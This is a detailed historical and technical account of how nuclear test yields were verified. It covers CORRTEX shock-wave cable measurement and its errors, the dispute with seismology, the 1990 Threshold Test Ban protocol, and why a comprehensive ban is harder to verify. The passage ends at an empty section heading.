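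A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 microseconds (millionths of a second). Each pulse bounces back from the point where the shock front has crushed the cable, and its round-trip time gives the length of cable still intact. The front hits the cable first at the level of the bomb and then climbs it, so the intact length steadily shrinks. The recorder takes its starting time from the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that the bomb gives off when it explodes.

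Pythagoras' theorem converts the length of the cable into the radius of the shock front:

R(t) = √(d² + (L₀ − L(t))²)

Here d is the horizontal distance from the bomb to the cable, L₀ is the length of cable from the surface to the point that the shock crushes first, and L(t) is the length remaining at time t. The equation assumes a vertical cable and a spherical shock. Real holes bend, which complicates the calculation, and some shocks are far from spherical.

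Soviet engineers had a similar system. The explosion destroyed switches along its cable one after another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests*.

### The Los Alamos formula

The cable gives only a radius at each moment. To get a yield, the analyst compares those radii with a formula that American scientists had fitted to data from earlier tests:

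R = a · W^(1/3) · (t / W^(1/3))^b

R is the radius of the shock front in metres, W the yield in kilotons and t the time since detonation in milliseconds. Lamb and OTA use 6.29 for a and 0.475 for b. The cube roots appear because, in the same rock, a large explosion develops like a small one scaled up, so eight times the yield doubles every distance and time. The two constants have no such basis in theory, and different groups used different values. Lamb reports that even one group had changed its own values enough to shift its yield estimates by tens of percent.

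The table shows the formula's results for one millisecond after detonation. The last column assumes the satellite hole is exactly ten metres from the bomb.

| Yield | Radius of the shock front | Length of cable crushed |
|---|---|---|
| 75 kilotons | 13.4 metres | 8.9 metres |
| 150 kilotons | 15.1 metres | 11.3 metres |
| 300 kilotons | 17.1 metres | 13.8 metres |

A bomb of twice the legal yield pushes the shock front only about two metres farther, so small errors in distance become large errors in yield. For a 150-kiloton explosion, the formula gives about 216 kilotons if the analyst places the front one metre too far from the bomb, and about 101 if the analyst places it one metre too close. The Office of Technology Assessment put the error at roughly 50 kilotons per metre. The error is larger early in the measurement, when the front is closer to the bomb, and Lamb gives 77 kilotons per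 metre for the first usable readings.

The electronics are more than accurate enough. Lamb puts the typical timing error at half a billionth of a second, equivalent to about five centimetres of cable, or some three kilotons of yield. It is harder to determine where the cable is in relation to the bomb when they are at the bottom of two shafts 650 metres deep. Surveyors used lasers or gyroscopes to map the shafts. If the cable bends from side to side within its shaft, the length the shock crushes is greater than the distance the front has travelled, and an analyst who doesn't allow for this will overestimate the yield.

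At one pulse every 10 microseconds, the recorder gets about 200 useful readings of a 150-kiloton explosion, but averaging them cannot remove a mistake in the survey. A witness at a Senate hearing in 1987 claimed that hydrodynamic measurement by its nature eliminated bias. Lamb replied that it obviously did not, and that the size of the errors was what mattered.

### Why the rock usually doesn't matter

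The formula has no term for the type of rock, although rock affects how a shock wave spreads. In wet tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, the shock from a 150-kiloton explosion slows to nearly its final speed about 30 metres from the explosion. In dry alluvium, the loose gravel and sand that streams wash down from mountains, it travels more than 60 metres before slowing to that point.

Very close to a powerful explosion, where the shock is extremely strong, its radius grows as time to the power of 0.4 in any rock, so the type of rock would be nearly irrelevant. The State Department placed CORRTEX measurements in this "strong shock" region, which Lamb and OTA both call a misconception. In granite, the shock from a 150-kiloton explosion leaves the region about five metres from the centre, 80 microseconds after detonation. The canister that holds the bomb and its instruments can be 15 metres long,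 so the shock never has room to settle into this simple pattern. The exponent in the Los Alamos formula, 0.475 rather than 0.4, also shows the mistake.

The method depends on a pattern that American scientists found in their data. In the rocks they had tested, the curves of radius against time draw together for a while and then separate. During this "insensitive interval", a given yield produces nearly the same radius in granite, basalt, tuff and several other rocks. Most of these are silicates, and almost all the samples came from the Nevada Test Site. Nobody could fully explain the agreement. Scientists knew that some other kinds of rock behave quite differently, so a verifier had to find out what the ground at a foreign site was made of before assuming that the interval existed there.

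Analysts usually take the interval to run from 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds, multiplied by the cube root of the yield in kilotons. For a 150-kiloton explosion, it runs from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds, while the front travels from 11 to 24 metres. Because the interval depends on the yield being measured, the analyst guesses a yield, calculates a better one from the readings in the corresponding interval, and repeats until the answer stops changing.

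Lamb and OTA tested the formula on Piledriver, an American explosion in granite with an announced yield of 62 kilotons. They used records from SLIFER, an older way of measuring the same kind of cable, because all the CORRTEX data were secret. Each reading gives an estimate of the yield, and plotted against time the estimates form a U. They are too high at the beginning and end, where the formula does not match the shock's actual motion, and close to the true yield in the middle. The average within the insensitive interval was very close to 62 kilotons.

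The yield estimate depended heavily on the interval chosen. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the full Piledriver record gives estimates from about 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110, while a narrower window gives 45 to 75, averaging 60. They compare this to the judgements seismologists must make, since the analyst needs experience of similar explosions in similar rock to know which data to trust. The comparison is fair, although a fixed rule for the interval leaves less room for choosing a convenient answer than their example might suggest.

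The same procedure failed on a small explosion in dry alluvium. The estimates ranged from 30 to 82 percent of the true yield and averaged about 60 percent within the interval. An alert analyst would have seen that something was wrong because the estimates did not form a U, but could not have determined the correct yield from the shape of the curve. Dry alluvium was among the rocks that the Americans had tested, and Lamb notes that such trouble with small explosions in it was not uncommon. The result does not carry over directly to a 150-kiloton test, which designers would bury deeper. Still, underestimates help a cheat, since at 60 percent of the true yield, a 250-kiloton explosion would have measured as 150 kilotons.

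### What the host must allow

A seismologist can estimate a yield without the testing state's permission, but the hydrodynamic method requires that state to open its test site and design its test partly around the measurement.

| What the verifier needs | Reason |
|---|---|
| Advance notice of the test | The crew must drill the hole and install the cable beforehand |
| About ten weeks at the site | Monitors have to watch the drilling, the lowering of the bomb and the filling of the shaft |
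| Rock samples and drilling records | The formula works only in some rocks, and a dense layer can slow the shock |
| Limits on the length of the canister and the width of the bomb's hole | A large canister or hole can distort the shock |
| Limits on nearby cables and equipment | They can interfere with the measurement |

The limits on the canister matter because the cable runs along a single line and records only the shallowest point that the shock has crushed. A long canister can produce a cylindrical shock, which crushes the cable in a way that reflects only part of the yield. Van der Vink and Paine cite calculations in which placing the bomb at one end of an ordinary canister changed the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. An underestimate of that size could make a test of 450 kilotons or more look lawful. Energy can also rush along tunnels and short-circuit the cable before the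 shock arrives through the rock.

This kind of error is more dangerous than the seismic bias of the 1970s. The Soviet Union could only guess which way American seismologists were mistaken, but a state that designs its own canister can calculate how the canister will affect the cable and choose a design that makes the yield look smaller. Lamb therefore wanted more research. Scientists had used tests and simulations to look for troublesome arrangements, but not thoroughly, and nobody had used the method against a party trying to defeat it.

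This access also puts the host's secrets at risk. Foreign monitors would spend weeks on a weapons test site, where they could observe the preparations. They would have to examine the canister's exterior to check that it met the agreed limits, and this could reveal details of the design. The risk was greatest with directed-energy weapons, experimental devices meant to focus a bomb's energy on a target, because their canisters and instruments were larger and more complex. The monitors' cable would also pick up the electromagnetic pulse. The recorder uses the pulse only to start its clock, but a detailed analysis would show how the bomb was designed and how well it had worked.

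American engineers had designed the CORRTEX recorder not to capture this information, and the United States could insist on the same restriction for Soviet equipment in Nevada. The agreement would be reciprocal, and the American government judged that it could accept Soviet monitors there. Its weapons laboratories found the limits on canisters manageable for the tests they had planned over the next several years. Beyond that, OTA thought the government would have to weigh the restrictions on its own testing against what it learned about Soviet yields.

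To reduce the burden, the two sides could measure only the larger tests. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States insisted on the right to measure every Soviet test above 50 kilotons. The 1983 directive had specified that yields used to trigger verification were not to count as limits on testing. A 60-kiloton test would therefore remain lawful under the cap but bring foreign monitors to the site. Even with such a trigger, Lamb expected routine use of the method to keep dozens of monitors permanently at each country's test site.

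### The claim of 1.3

The State Department claimed that CORRTEX estimates agreed with chemical measurements of yield to within 15 percent for tests above 50 kilotons in Nevada Test Site rock. It expected an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan. By the Los Alamos formula, that factor is equivalent to locating the shock front of a 150-kiloton explosion to within about 70 centimetres one millisecond after detonation, with all sources of error included.

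CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 only for tests above 50 kilotons in rock similar to that of past American tests. According to van der Vink and Paine, officials often left out the condition about rock when they publicly compared CORRTEX with seismology. The accuracy also depended on the host country agreeing to a test arrangement that did not distort the shock wave.

The evidence was weaker than the number of tests suggested. In March 1986 an unnamed official told reporters that the Americans had used the method on about 100 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers New Plan on A-Tests*. Lamb also gives a figure of about 100, but in those tests the cable was in the same hole as the bomb. Of the experiments behind the 1986 claim, Van der Vink and Paine count only four that used a satellite hole, the arrangement proposed for the Soviet Union. SLIFER records from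 satellite holes for several dozen older explosions give the claim some further support. But Lamb knew of no systematic review of the method's accuracy, and OTA reported that some scientists thought the uncertainty would be somewhat larger than 1.3.

Officials also presented the method as fundamentally different from seismology. A White House statement from August 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988) describes CORRTEX as a "direct" measurement and the most accurate technique available. Lamb rejected the distinction. In both methods, an instrument records a signal that has travelled from the explosion through rock, so the analyst has to know how the signal varies with yield and how the rock changes it. Measuring from ten metres away removes most of the rock between the bomb and the instrument, but makes the result more sensitive to the canister and the ground immediately around it.

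### Useless against a secret test

The CORRTEX cable has to be in place before the bomb explodes, so the host must tell the verifier when and where the test will happen. CORRTEX therefore performs only one of the three tasks of monitoring, estimating the yield. It cannot detect an unannounced test or distinguish an explosion from an earthquake.

Under a cap this is a tolerable weakness. A state that wanted to fire 300 kilotons would be unlikely to do so beside a foreign cable. It could leave the test unannounced, or announce it as a 40-kiloton test to stay below the trigger for measurement. Seismometers abroad would easily detect an explosion that large, though, and 300 kilotons is more than seven times 40, far too large a difference to explain by even a factor-of-two error. Seismology could deal with these crude forms of cheating, leaving CORRTEX to measure the announced tests near the limit.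 Lamb did see one loophole. A state could call a weapon test a peaceful explosion, and if its planned yield was 150 kilotons or less, nobody would have the right to measure it on site unless the two governments also amended the 1976 treaty.

Under a total ban there are no lawful tests to announce, so there is no occasion to install the cable. OTA wrote that hydrodynamic methods were "neither intended nor able" to detect, identify or measure secret tests, and that they did not apply to a comprehensive ban. Lamb reached the same conclusion.

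The British government agreed, although it rated the method's accuracy more highly. In May 1986 Lord Trefgarne, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that CORRTEX gave significantly more accurate yields than seismology, but was "not relevant" to verifying a comprehensive ban because the sensor had to be very close to the bomb (Hansard, 1986). Asked in the House of Commons in October 1988 about OTA's comparison of the two methods, the minister Archie Hamilton replied that CORRTEX measured known tests with the cooperation of both parties and was "of no value in monitoring unnotified tests" (Hansard, 1988).

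The method also would not have helped much with a very low cap. The insensitive interval moves closer to the bomb as the yield falls, and for a one-kiloton test it lies only 2 to 4.5 metres from the centre. The crew would have to drill a second shaft within about three metres of the first and keep it there to a depth of perhaps 250 metres, which was at or beyond the ability of drillers at the time. The canister could ruin the measurement of a small test even if it would hardly disturb that of a large one, and a survey error of a few centimetres would matter much more. Designers often fired small tests in alluvium or tunnels, where the formula was least reliable. Lamb and OTA concluded that the method could not verify a cap below several tens of kilotons with confidence.

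Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post on nuclear policy at the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that people in the government who wanted to slow progress towards a test ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues". In the passage that van der Vink and Paine quote, he explains that the more time negotiators spent on a method irrelevant to a total ban, the easier it would be to resist demands for one. Gaffney opposed a ban himself and knew the officials he was describing, so his account is good evidence of why some of them favoured CORRTEX, though their motives do not affect its accuracy.

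## Whether close measurement was necessary, 1988–1990

The Reagan administration wanted a CORRTEX cable beside every large Soviet test because it thought seismology too inaccurate to verify a 150-kiloton cap. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment agreed that verifying a cap requires good yield estimates, but disputed that the measurements had to be made a few metres from the explosion. It concluded that seismologists could match the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX once the Americans had calibrated the Soviet test site.

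### Three measurements of one explosion

The factor of two that officials quoted for seismology came from P waves alone, at a site the Americans had never calibrated. An explosion also sends out slower waves, which give separate estimates of its yield. Continental crust guides Lg waves for thousands of kilometres, but oceanic crust does not. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface. A seismologist can use surface waves to calculate the seismic moment, a measure of the force at the source, while correcting for any strain that the explosion released from the surrounding rock.

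The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, combined these measurements for American tests in Nevada. The table gives the factors of uncertainty that OTA reported. The last column shows the weights that minimize the combined error.

| Measurement in Nevada | Factor of uncertainty | Best weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| P waves | 1.45 | 59 percent |
| Lg waves | 1.74 | 27 percent |
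| Seismic moment | 2.13 | 14 percent |
| All three combined | 1.33 | |

It may seem odd that adding two worse measurements to a good one improves it. They help because their errors are independent, as the agency's scientists found: a test that reads too high on P waves is no more likely than any other to read too high on Lg waves, so the errors partly cancel. For independent errors, the combined factor F follows from

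1/(ln F)² = 1/(ln 1.45)² + 1/(ln 1.74)² + 1/(ln 2.13)²

which gives 1.33. The logarithms appear because errors in yield multiply. The weights matter too. A plain average of the three would have a factor of about 1.40, only slightly better than P waves alone.

### What averaging leaves behind

For Soviet tests near 150 kilotons, OTA expected the same combination to reach only 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration, because the formulas came from Nevada. Combining measurements reduces only the random error. Suppose the three formulas overestimated every Soviet yield by 40, 20 and 10 percent. With the weights above, the average would be about 30 percent too high, no matter how many tests were measured.

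The gap between 1.33 and OTA's range for Soviet tests roughly shows how large this systematic uncertainty was. If it was independent of the random error, the site correction was uncertain by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.45.

Calibration directly reduces that part of the uncertainty. With calibration, OTA expected a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests, the same as the administration claimed for CORRTEX. Soviet seismologists, who knew their own yields, told American colleagues that they achieved a factor of 1.2. OTA suggested using CORRTEX to measure the calibration explosions, after which the Americans could remove the cables and rely on seismology.

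It is harder to say how many calibration explosions this would take. OTA warned that a calibration holds only where the geology stays much the same, so a large or varied site needs more of them. CORRTEX's own error also carries over into the calibration. If CORRTEX is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 and the seismic readings by 1.33, a correction based on one explosion alone would leave later estimates uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, no better than with no calibration. Ten explosions would reduce that to about 1.36. The Americans already had other evidence about the site, which would have helped most at the beginning of calibration, but even with it, one or two explosions were probably too few to reach 1.3.

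Data from Nevada support the same conclusion. Garbin (1989), in *Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS*, examined 253 tests recorded by four stations that Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, operated within about 400 kilometres of the test site. For the 66 tests between 80 and 250 kilotons, he found an uncertainty factor of 1.21. That factor describes one standard deviation, so it must be squared for a rough comparison with OTA's. The result is about 1.46, almost exactly OTA's figure for P waves alone.

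Sandia's routine estimates were better, at about 1.35 on the same scale. But its analysts had so many past tests on file that they could usually compare a new one with another of similar size and depth less than a kilometre away. Garbin doubted that anyone would have such detail for a foreign site. He also thought the hydrodynamic method seemed to measure individual American tests better than seismology did, without extensive calibration, though he called it "very intrusive". His figures suggest that OTA's 1.3 depended on a good supply of calibration data, but they don't refute it, because he used only the first P-wave movements and did not combine them with Lg waves or seismic moment.

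Seismology also matched CORRTEX's accuracy only for large tests. OTA noted that below 50 kilotons the slower waves may be too weak to reach stations outside the Soviet Union, so seismologists would need stations inside it. Below 10 kilotons the uncertainty might be greater whatever they did. Garbin found an uncertainty factor of 1.66 for Nevada tests under 20 kilotons, or roughly 2.8 on OTA's scale. This hardly mattered for a 150-kiloton cap, since nobody could mistake a 20-kiloton test for a violation.

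### Two readings of an American test

In 1988 the two governments tried out each other's methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one test in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada to watch the Americans use CORRTEX on an American bomb. According to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The two figures probably came from the two cables, one in the satellite hole and one in the bomb's own shaft. Under a headline about CORRTEX registering an American "violation", the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, recording from far away, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

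The State Department said the test had stayed within the limit, and it very likely had. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX read 11 to 16 percent too high, well within a factor of 1.3. The higher reading would be off by more than that factor only if the true yield was below about 125 kilotons. So the experiment gave no sign that CORRTEX performed worse than its supporters claimed.

The test did not show that seismology was the better method, because it was only one test, the figures reached the public through newspapers, and the Soviet side had an obvious interest in the result. The exact match between the seismic estimate and the planned yield must also owe something to luck, since Soviet seismologists claimed accuracy only to within a factor of 1.2. The readings do illustrate that a measurement from a cable ten metres from the bomb can still put the yield of a lawful test above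 the limit.

### Four Soviet yields

Better evidence on seismology came in 1989, when the Soviet journal *Atomnaya Energiya* published the yields of many past explosions in Kazakhstan. A seismic array in Norway had recorded the Lg waves from four of the more recent explosions. Van der Vink and Paine report that all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3, although the signals were weak and had travelled far.

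This supports OTA's forecast, but four explosions cannot establish it. If Lg estimates for Kazakhstan had the same uncertainty factor as in Nevada, 1.74, all four would fall within a factor of 1.3 about one time in six. A line fitted to only four points also tends to pass close to them. And the yields came from the Soviet government, and nobody outside it had checked them.

Six more yields could have made a stronger test. One was from the Soviet explosion in the joint experiment, and the other five were from earlier explosions, whose yields Moscow had disclosed to Washington during ratification. The American government refused to publish the six yields. Van der Vink and Paine write that the Soviet Union had given permission. The evidence is a sworn statement by Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him so. The former American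 ambassador to the talks said that the two sides had never agreed on release. The council, Paine's employer, sued for the data under the Freedom of Information Act, but a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### The administration's objections

At a House hearing in June 1988, administration witnesses called the OTA study "flawed" and said nobody should use it to challenge the course of the negotiations. The Foreign Affairs Committee asked them for technical evidence. When they provided none, the chairman wrote in a foreword to the published hearing that their charges were unsupported. This account comes from van der Vink and Paine. Van der Vink had directed the study, but they quote the foreword.

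Robert Barker of the Defense Department had raised a more serious objection in 1987, when he told the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on the yields of Soviet explosions, only extrapolations from tests in different geology. He was right that they were extrapolating, and OTA's factor of 1.3 for Kazakhstan was a forecast. But the administration's factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX, which also rested on tests in Nevada, was a forecast too. Barker's objection is therefore a good reason to calibrate the Soviet site but not much of a reason to prefer one instrument over another.

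The administration's comparison was also uneven because it assumed full Soviet cooperation for CORRTEX and none for seismology. CORRTEX needed detailed knowledge of the rock and strict rules about how the host placed the bomb, and van der Vink and Paine point out that the same knowledge and rules would have improved the seismic estimates.

The government had also turned down chances to get the missing data. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea. In June 1988 the administration told the Foreign Affairs Committee that comparing readings from stations on Soviet territory with CORRTEX measurements would serve "no practical purpose". In the same response, it complained of too little data to support the accuracy seismologists claimed.

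### The charge of delay

Van der Vink and Paine think these refusals were deliberate. They argue that officials dismissed seismology as unproven while limiting the collection of data that could have proved it. In their view, officials did this because a long negotiation over CORRTEX would hold off a total ban, which CORRTEX could not help verify. They cite Frank Gaffney's account of his former colleagues, as well as White House officials who told *Scientific American* in 1988 that they hoped an appearance of progress would draw attention away from supporters of a ban.

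Barker, described as a leader of the test negotiations, openly opposed a ban. *Nuclear Testing* records a 1988 panel discussion in which he and Cochran argued over why the government wanted to go on testing. Barker said that as long as the United States depended on nuclear weapons, it would have to test them, mainly to fit warheads to new missiles and aircraft as Soviet defences improved. Cochran replied that the real aim was to develop new weapons. As evidence, he said that the administration had opposed a Senate bill to stop tests above one kiloton even when the bill allowed a few reliability tests.

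There is strong evidence that some officials wanted delay, but it is less clear that CORRTEX caused much delay. A government that believed what Barker said would have refused a total ban in any case. One of van der Vink and Paine's examples fits their explanation badly. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, then withdrew the offer after the Soviets had accepted it. It withdrew because of the export controls that followed the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and Jimmy Carter, who wanted a total ban, was still president.

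The White House did not keep American seismologists out of the Soviet Union for long. The Natural Resources Defense Council had arranged three temporary stations around the Kazakh test site in 1986. In April 1988 the US Geological Survey, a government agency, joined American universities and the Soviet Academy of Sciences in a programme to install more stations.

The Soviet government could have refused to discuss CORRTEX. A foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that it had gone along because it did not want to offend Washington while the two countries were negotiating over missiles and conventional forces. Cochran had guessed at a related motive in 1988, which was that settling the old treaty was supposed to lead to talks about lower limits. The administration of George H. W. Bush put off those talks. When it sent the treaties to the Senate in 1990, it said it would not consider further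 limits until after a period of implementation, whose length it did not state.

### The 1990 protocol

The new protocol to the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974) gave each side the right to use both methods. A separate protocol covered peaceful explosions.

| Planned yield of the test | Rights of the verifying side |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the site, take rock samples, measure the shaft and watch the crew lower the bomb |
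| Above 50 kilotons | Measure the shock wave beside the bomb, record seismic waves at three stations in the host country, or both |
| 50 kilotons or less | Measure the shock wave of the largest tests, but only in years when the host held too few above 50 |

For a test above 50 kilotons, the right of inspection applied only if the verifier did not measure the shock wave.

By June each year, each side had to say how many tests above 35 kilotons and how many above 50 kilotons it planned for the following year. At least 200 days before each test that the other side could monitor, the host had to give the date, place, depth and rock type, and say whether the planned yield was above either figure. The verifier then had 20 days to choose its methods. If it chose any, the host had to supply a detailed description of the geology at least 120 days before the test.

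The rules for hydrodynamic measurement dealt with most of the weaknesses critics had found in CORRTEX. The host had to drill the satellite hole about 11 metres from a vertical shaft. In a standard test, the canister holding the bomb could be no longer than 12 metres, which limited how far its shape could distort the shock. The host also supplied devices that blocked any cable signal unrelated to the yield, to protect the bomb's design secrets. As many as 35 foreign monitors could be at the test site for a standard test. Seismic measurement required no more than five at each of the three stations, and none at the test site.

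The protocol required each of those stations to receive Lg waves from a 150-kiloton test clearly above the background noise. This requirement suited the combined method that OTA had described. One of the three Soviet stations was Obninsk.

Several provisions let the verifier use cable measurements to calibrate its seismology. If a host planned a large test in an unusual arrangement, where cable measurements might be inaccurate, the verifier could demand a reference test nearby in a standard arrangement, measure it with the cable, and compare the seismic signals from the two tests. A host that held few large tests still had to let the other side measure two of its biggest each year for five years, and one a year after that. The protocol's stated purpose for this was to build confidence and improve the verifier's "national technical means", in effect its seismology. Used in full, this right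 would give the verifier at least ten calibration explosions in five years, though smaller ones would be less useful for judging tests near 150 kilotons. The same right to two measurements a year applied at any new test site, where the old calibration might not hold.

The evidence fits OTA's view of what the cap needed better than the administration's. A verifier had to know where each test would take place and in what rock, and had to measure enough explosions independently to correct the seismic formulas. CORRTEX was a sensible choice for those measurements because it could be used without revealing the bomb's design. Other methods could have served the same purpose, including an exchange of bombs whose yields both sides knew. All of these methods needed the host's cooperation. Using a CORRTEX cable at every large test would still have helped check each result, especially in parts of the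 site with unfamiliar geology. But it would have brought dozens of foreigners to the site each time, and its accuracy would have been roughly the same as that of calibrated seismology.

The Senate consented to both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990. Van der Vink and Paine note that its resolution endorsed both further weapon tests and negotiations towards a total ban. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. The treaty came into force on 11 December, and the new measurement rights were to begin 200 days later. The Soviet Union had already held its last nuclear test, on 24 October, so the Americans never used the protocol to measure a Soviet explosion.

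## Where a total ban is harder to verify, from the 1980s to now

The 1990 protocol dealt with large tests that a government had announced in advance. CORRTEX is no help under a total ban, where the verifier must find explosions that somebody may be trying to hide and then show that they were nuclear. The *Executive Summary* of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study described how hard this would be at four levels.

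### From 10 kilotons down to nothing

OTA considered stations outside the Soviet Union sufficient for detecting tests above 10 kilotons, because there was no believable way to hide a test that large. For a cap of 10 kilotons, it also wanted stations inside the country to measure yields more accurately.

At yields from one or two kilotons up to 10, a determined state could perhaps muffle a test by firing it in a large salt cavity. The verifier would then need stations throughout the Soviet Union, rules about large chemical explosions, and strict limits on how the host arranged its tests. With these, most experts thought they could monitor a cap of about 5 kilotons. Their estimates ran from 1 to 10 kilotons, partly because they disagreed about what Moscow would accept.

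Explosions below one or two kilotons could also be muffled in granite and other common rocks. A dense network inside the country might still detect them, but OTA found no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably distinguish their signals from those of small earthquakes and routine blasting.

The fourth level was a total ban. Even the best network has some yield below which it cannot give high confidence, so part of a total ban can never be checked reliably. OTA still thought a government could reasonably call a ban adequately verified if its benefits outweighed the harm that undetected tests below that yield might do.

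Much of the difficulty comes from possible cheating. OTA expected outside stations to identify explosions of about one kiloton if nobody tried to hide them.

### Why small explosions are hard to identify

With enough stations inside the Soviet Union, a seismic network could in principle reach almost any sensitivity. But a more sensitive network records more earthquakes. *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* (Hafemeister, 2007) gives about 7,000 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4 and 60,000 above magnitude 3. Lowering the threshold from magnitude 4 to 3 therefore gives analysts more than eight times as many earthquakes to explain.

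Analysts can rule out most detected seismic events as explosions by location alone, since about 70 percent happen under the oceans. For the rest, one of the best methods compares P waves with surface waves, which are weaker in an explosion than in an earthquake of the same P-wave magnitude. Small events often produce surface waves too faint to measure, so analysts need stations closer to the source, where they can compare compressional waves with shear waves.

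That comparison cannot distinguish mine and quarry blasts from nuclear tests, because both are explosions. Large quarries usually set off their charges in sequence, about a fifth of a second apart, which breaks the rock better and shakes the ground less. The sequence can leave a recognisable pattern in the signal, which is good evidence of an industrial blast. The absence of a pattern proves little, because a company can also fire its charges all at once. Industrial blasts of one to ten kilotons happen less than once a year, so an ordinary nuclear test of that size would stand out. A muffled test might not, because its signal could be as weak as that of a much smaller, more common blast.

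Seismologists call muffling "decoupling". A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over a much larger area, and the walls flex and spring back instead of breaking. According to OTA, this can reduce the signal by a factor of 70 at low frequencies but probably only 7 to 10 at high ones. High frequencies fade with distance, which is another reason to have stations nearby.

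High frequencies also help detect a test timed to coincide with an earthquake. A Norwegian recording that OTA reproduced shows a large Soviet earthquake and, about a minute later, a half-kiloton nuclear test. The explosion is invisible in the ordinary record but clear once the analyst filters out the low frequencies.

### The 1996 treaty and its network

Muffling had influenced test-ban policy long before OTA's study. Around 1960 the physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter claimed that a huge cavity could make a 300-kiloton explosion look like one kiloton. Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, considers their claim a major reason the United States settled in 1963 for a treaty that still allowed underground tests. Scientists later lowered the estimated muffling factor from 300 to 70.

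The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. The five nuclear-armed states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand it to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which stop short of one, remain lawful. These experiments use much of the same equipment as very small nuclear tests, and states conduct both underground, so it is hard to tell from outside whether an experiment had a tiny nuclear yield or none.

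The treaty's International Monitoring System is to have 321 stations, supported by 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 are seismic, and the others monitor sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, or airborne radioactive material. The designers aimed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons, or one kiloton. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, Floyd (2026), the head of the organisation that runs the network, said that it could now detect explosions of 500 tons, but added that this was still not zero.

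The negotiators did not expect the instruments alone to settle every case. *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) lists confidence-building measures, consultations and on-site inspections as other tools for events below 500 tons. An inspection is the most useful of these for a doubtful event, but nobody can demand one until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine whose ratifications are missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

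### The Senate debate of 1999

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 after a short debate in which opponents emphasized that tests could be muffled. Trent Lott, the majority leader, argued that muffling by a factor of 70 would make a 70-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test, which the network would miss. James Woolsey, a former director of Central Intelligence, made the narrower claim that nobody could verify a limit of zero.

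Sykes replied that the factor of 70 came from one American test of 0.38 kilotons, in a salt cavity left by an earlier and larger nuclear explosion, and that Lott was applying it to a bomb about 180 times as powerful. The largest muffled test on record, a Soviet one of 8 to 10 kilotons in 1976, was only partly muffled, and many stations recorded it. Sykes knew of no muffled nuclear test in hard rock, and estimated that the largest suitable cavities in such rock could fully muffle only about 1.5 kilotons. A cheating state would also have to dig the cavity in secret and keep radioactive gas from escaping through cracks. Two American societies of earth scientists had said during the debate that muffling was believable only for states with long experience of testing, and only up to a few kilotons. Lott's figure was therefore too high by at least a factor of ten.

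None of this refutes Woolsey, because Sykes was judging the network against the official American goal of identifying concealed tests of a few kilotons. Sykes quoted the physicist Richard Garwin, who told the Senate that a test would have to exceed about 10 kilotons to be of much use in developing a hydrogen bomb. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, objected that a scrupulous United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" against states that tested up to the limit of detection. Robinson and Garwin disagreed mainly about what a weapons designer can learn from a small test, which seismology cannot determine.

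### False alarms and upper limits

A ban can also lead to false accusations, because an earthquake can look like a bomb. On 14 August 1997 Russia conducted what it called a subcritical experiment at its test site on Novaya Zemlya, and two days later a small earthquake shook the nearby Kara Sea. The US government first located the earthquake with only two seismic stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and somebody entered the position of an old nuclear test as its location. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued an alert that Russia had probably tested a bomb, and American diplomats protested to Moscow.

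The international data centre had placed the event well offshore within hours. Seismologists in four countries identified it as an earthquake within weeks. In November the CIA conceded that it was almost certainly not nuclear, but maintained that nobody could tell whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Sykes disagreed, because an explosion in the sea would have left a distinctive peak in the signal.

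When the instruments record nothing, the verifier can still set an upper limit on yield. In 1999 the *Washington Times* reported a suspected Russian test on 23 September. Norwegian instruments could have detected an event of magnitude 1.84 at Novaya Zemlya that day but recorded none. Sykes calculated that any explosion there must have been smaller than about one ton, or probably no more than 15 tons if fully muffled. He thought Russia could learn as much from a lawful experiment as from so small a test. Yield therefore matters under a ban too, but for judging how serious a possible violation would be rather than for deciding whether one occurred.

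### How far the floor has moved

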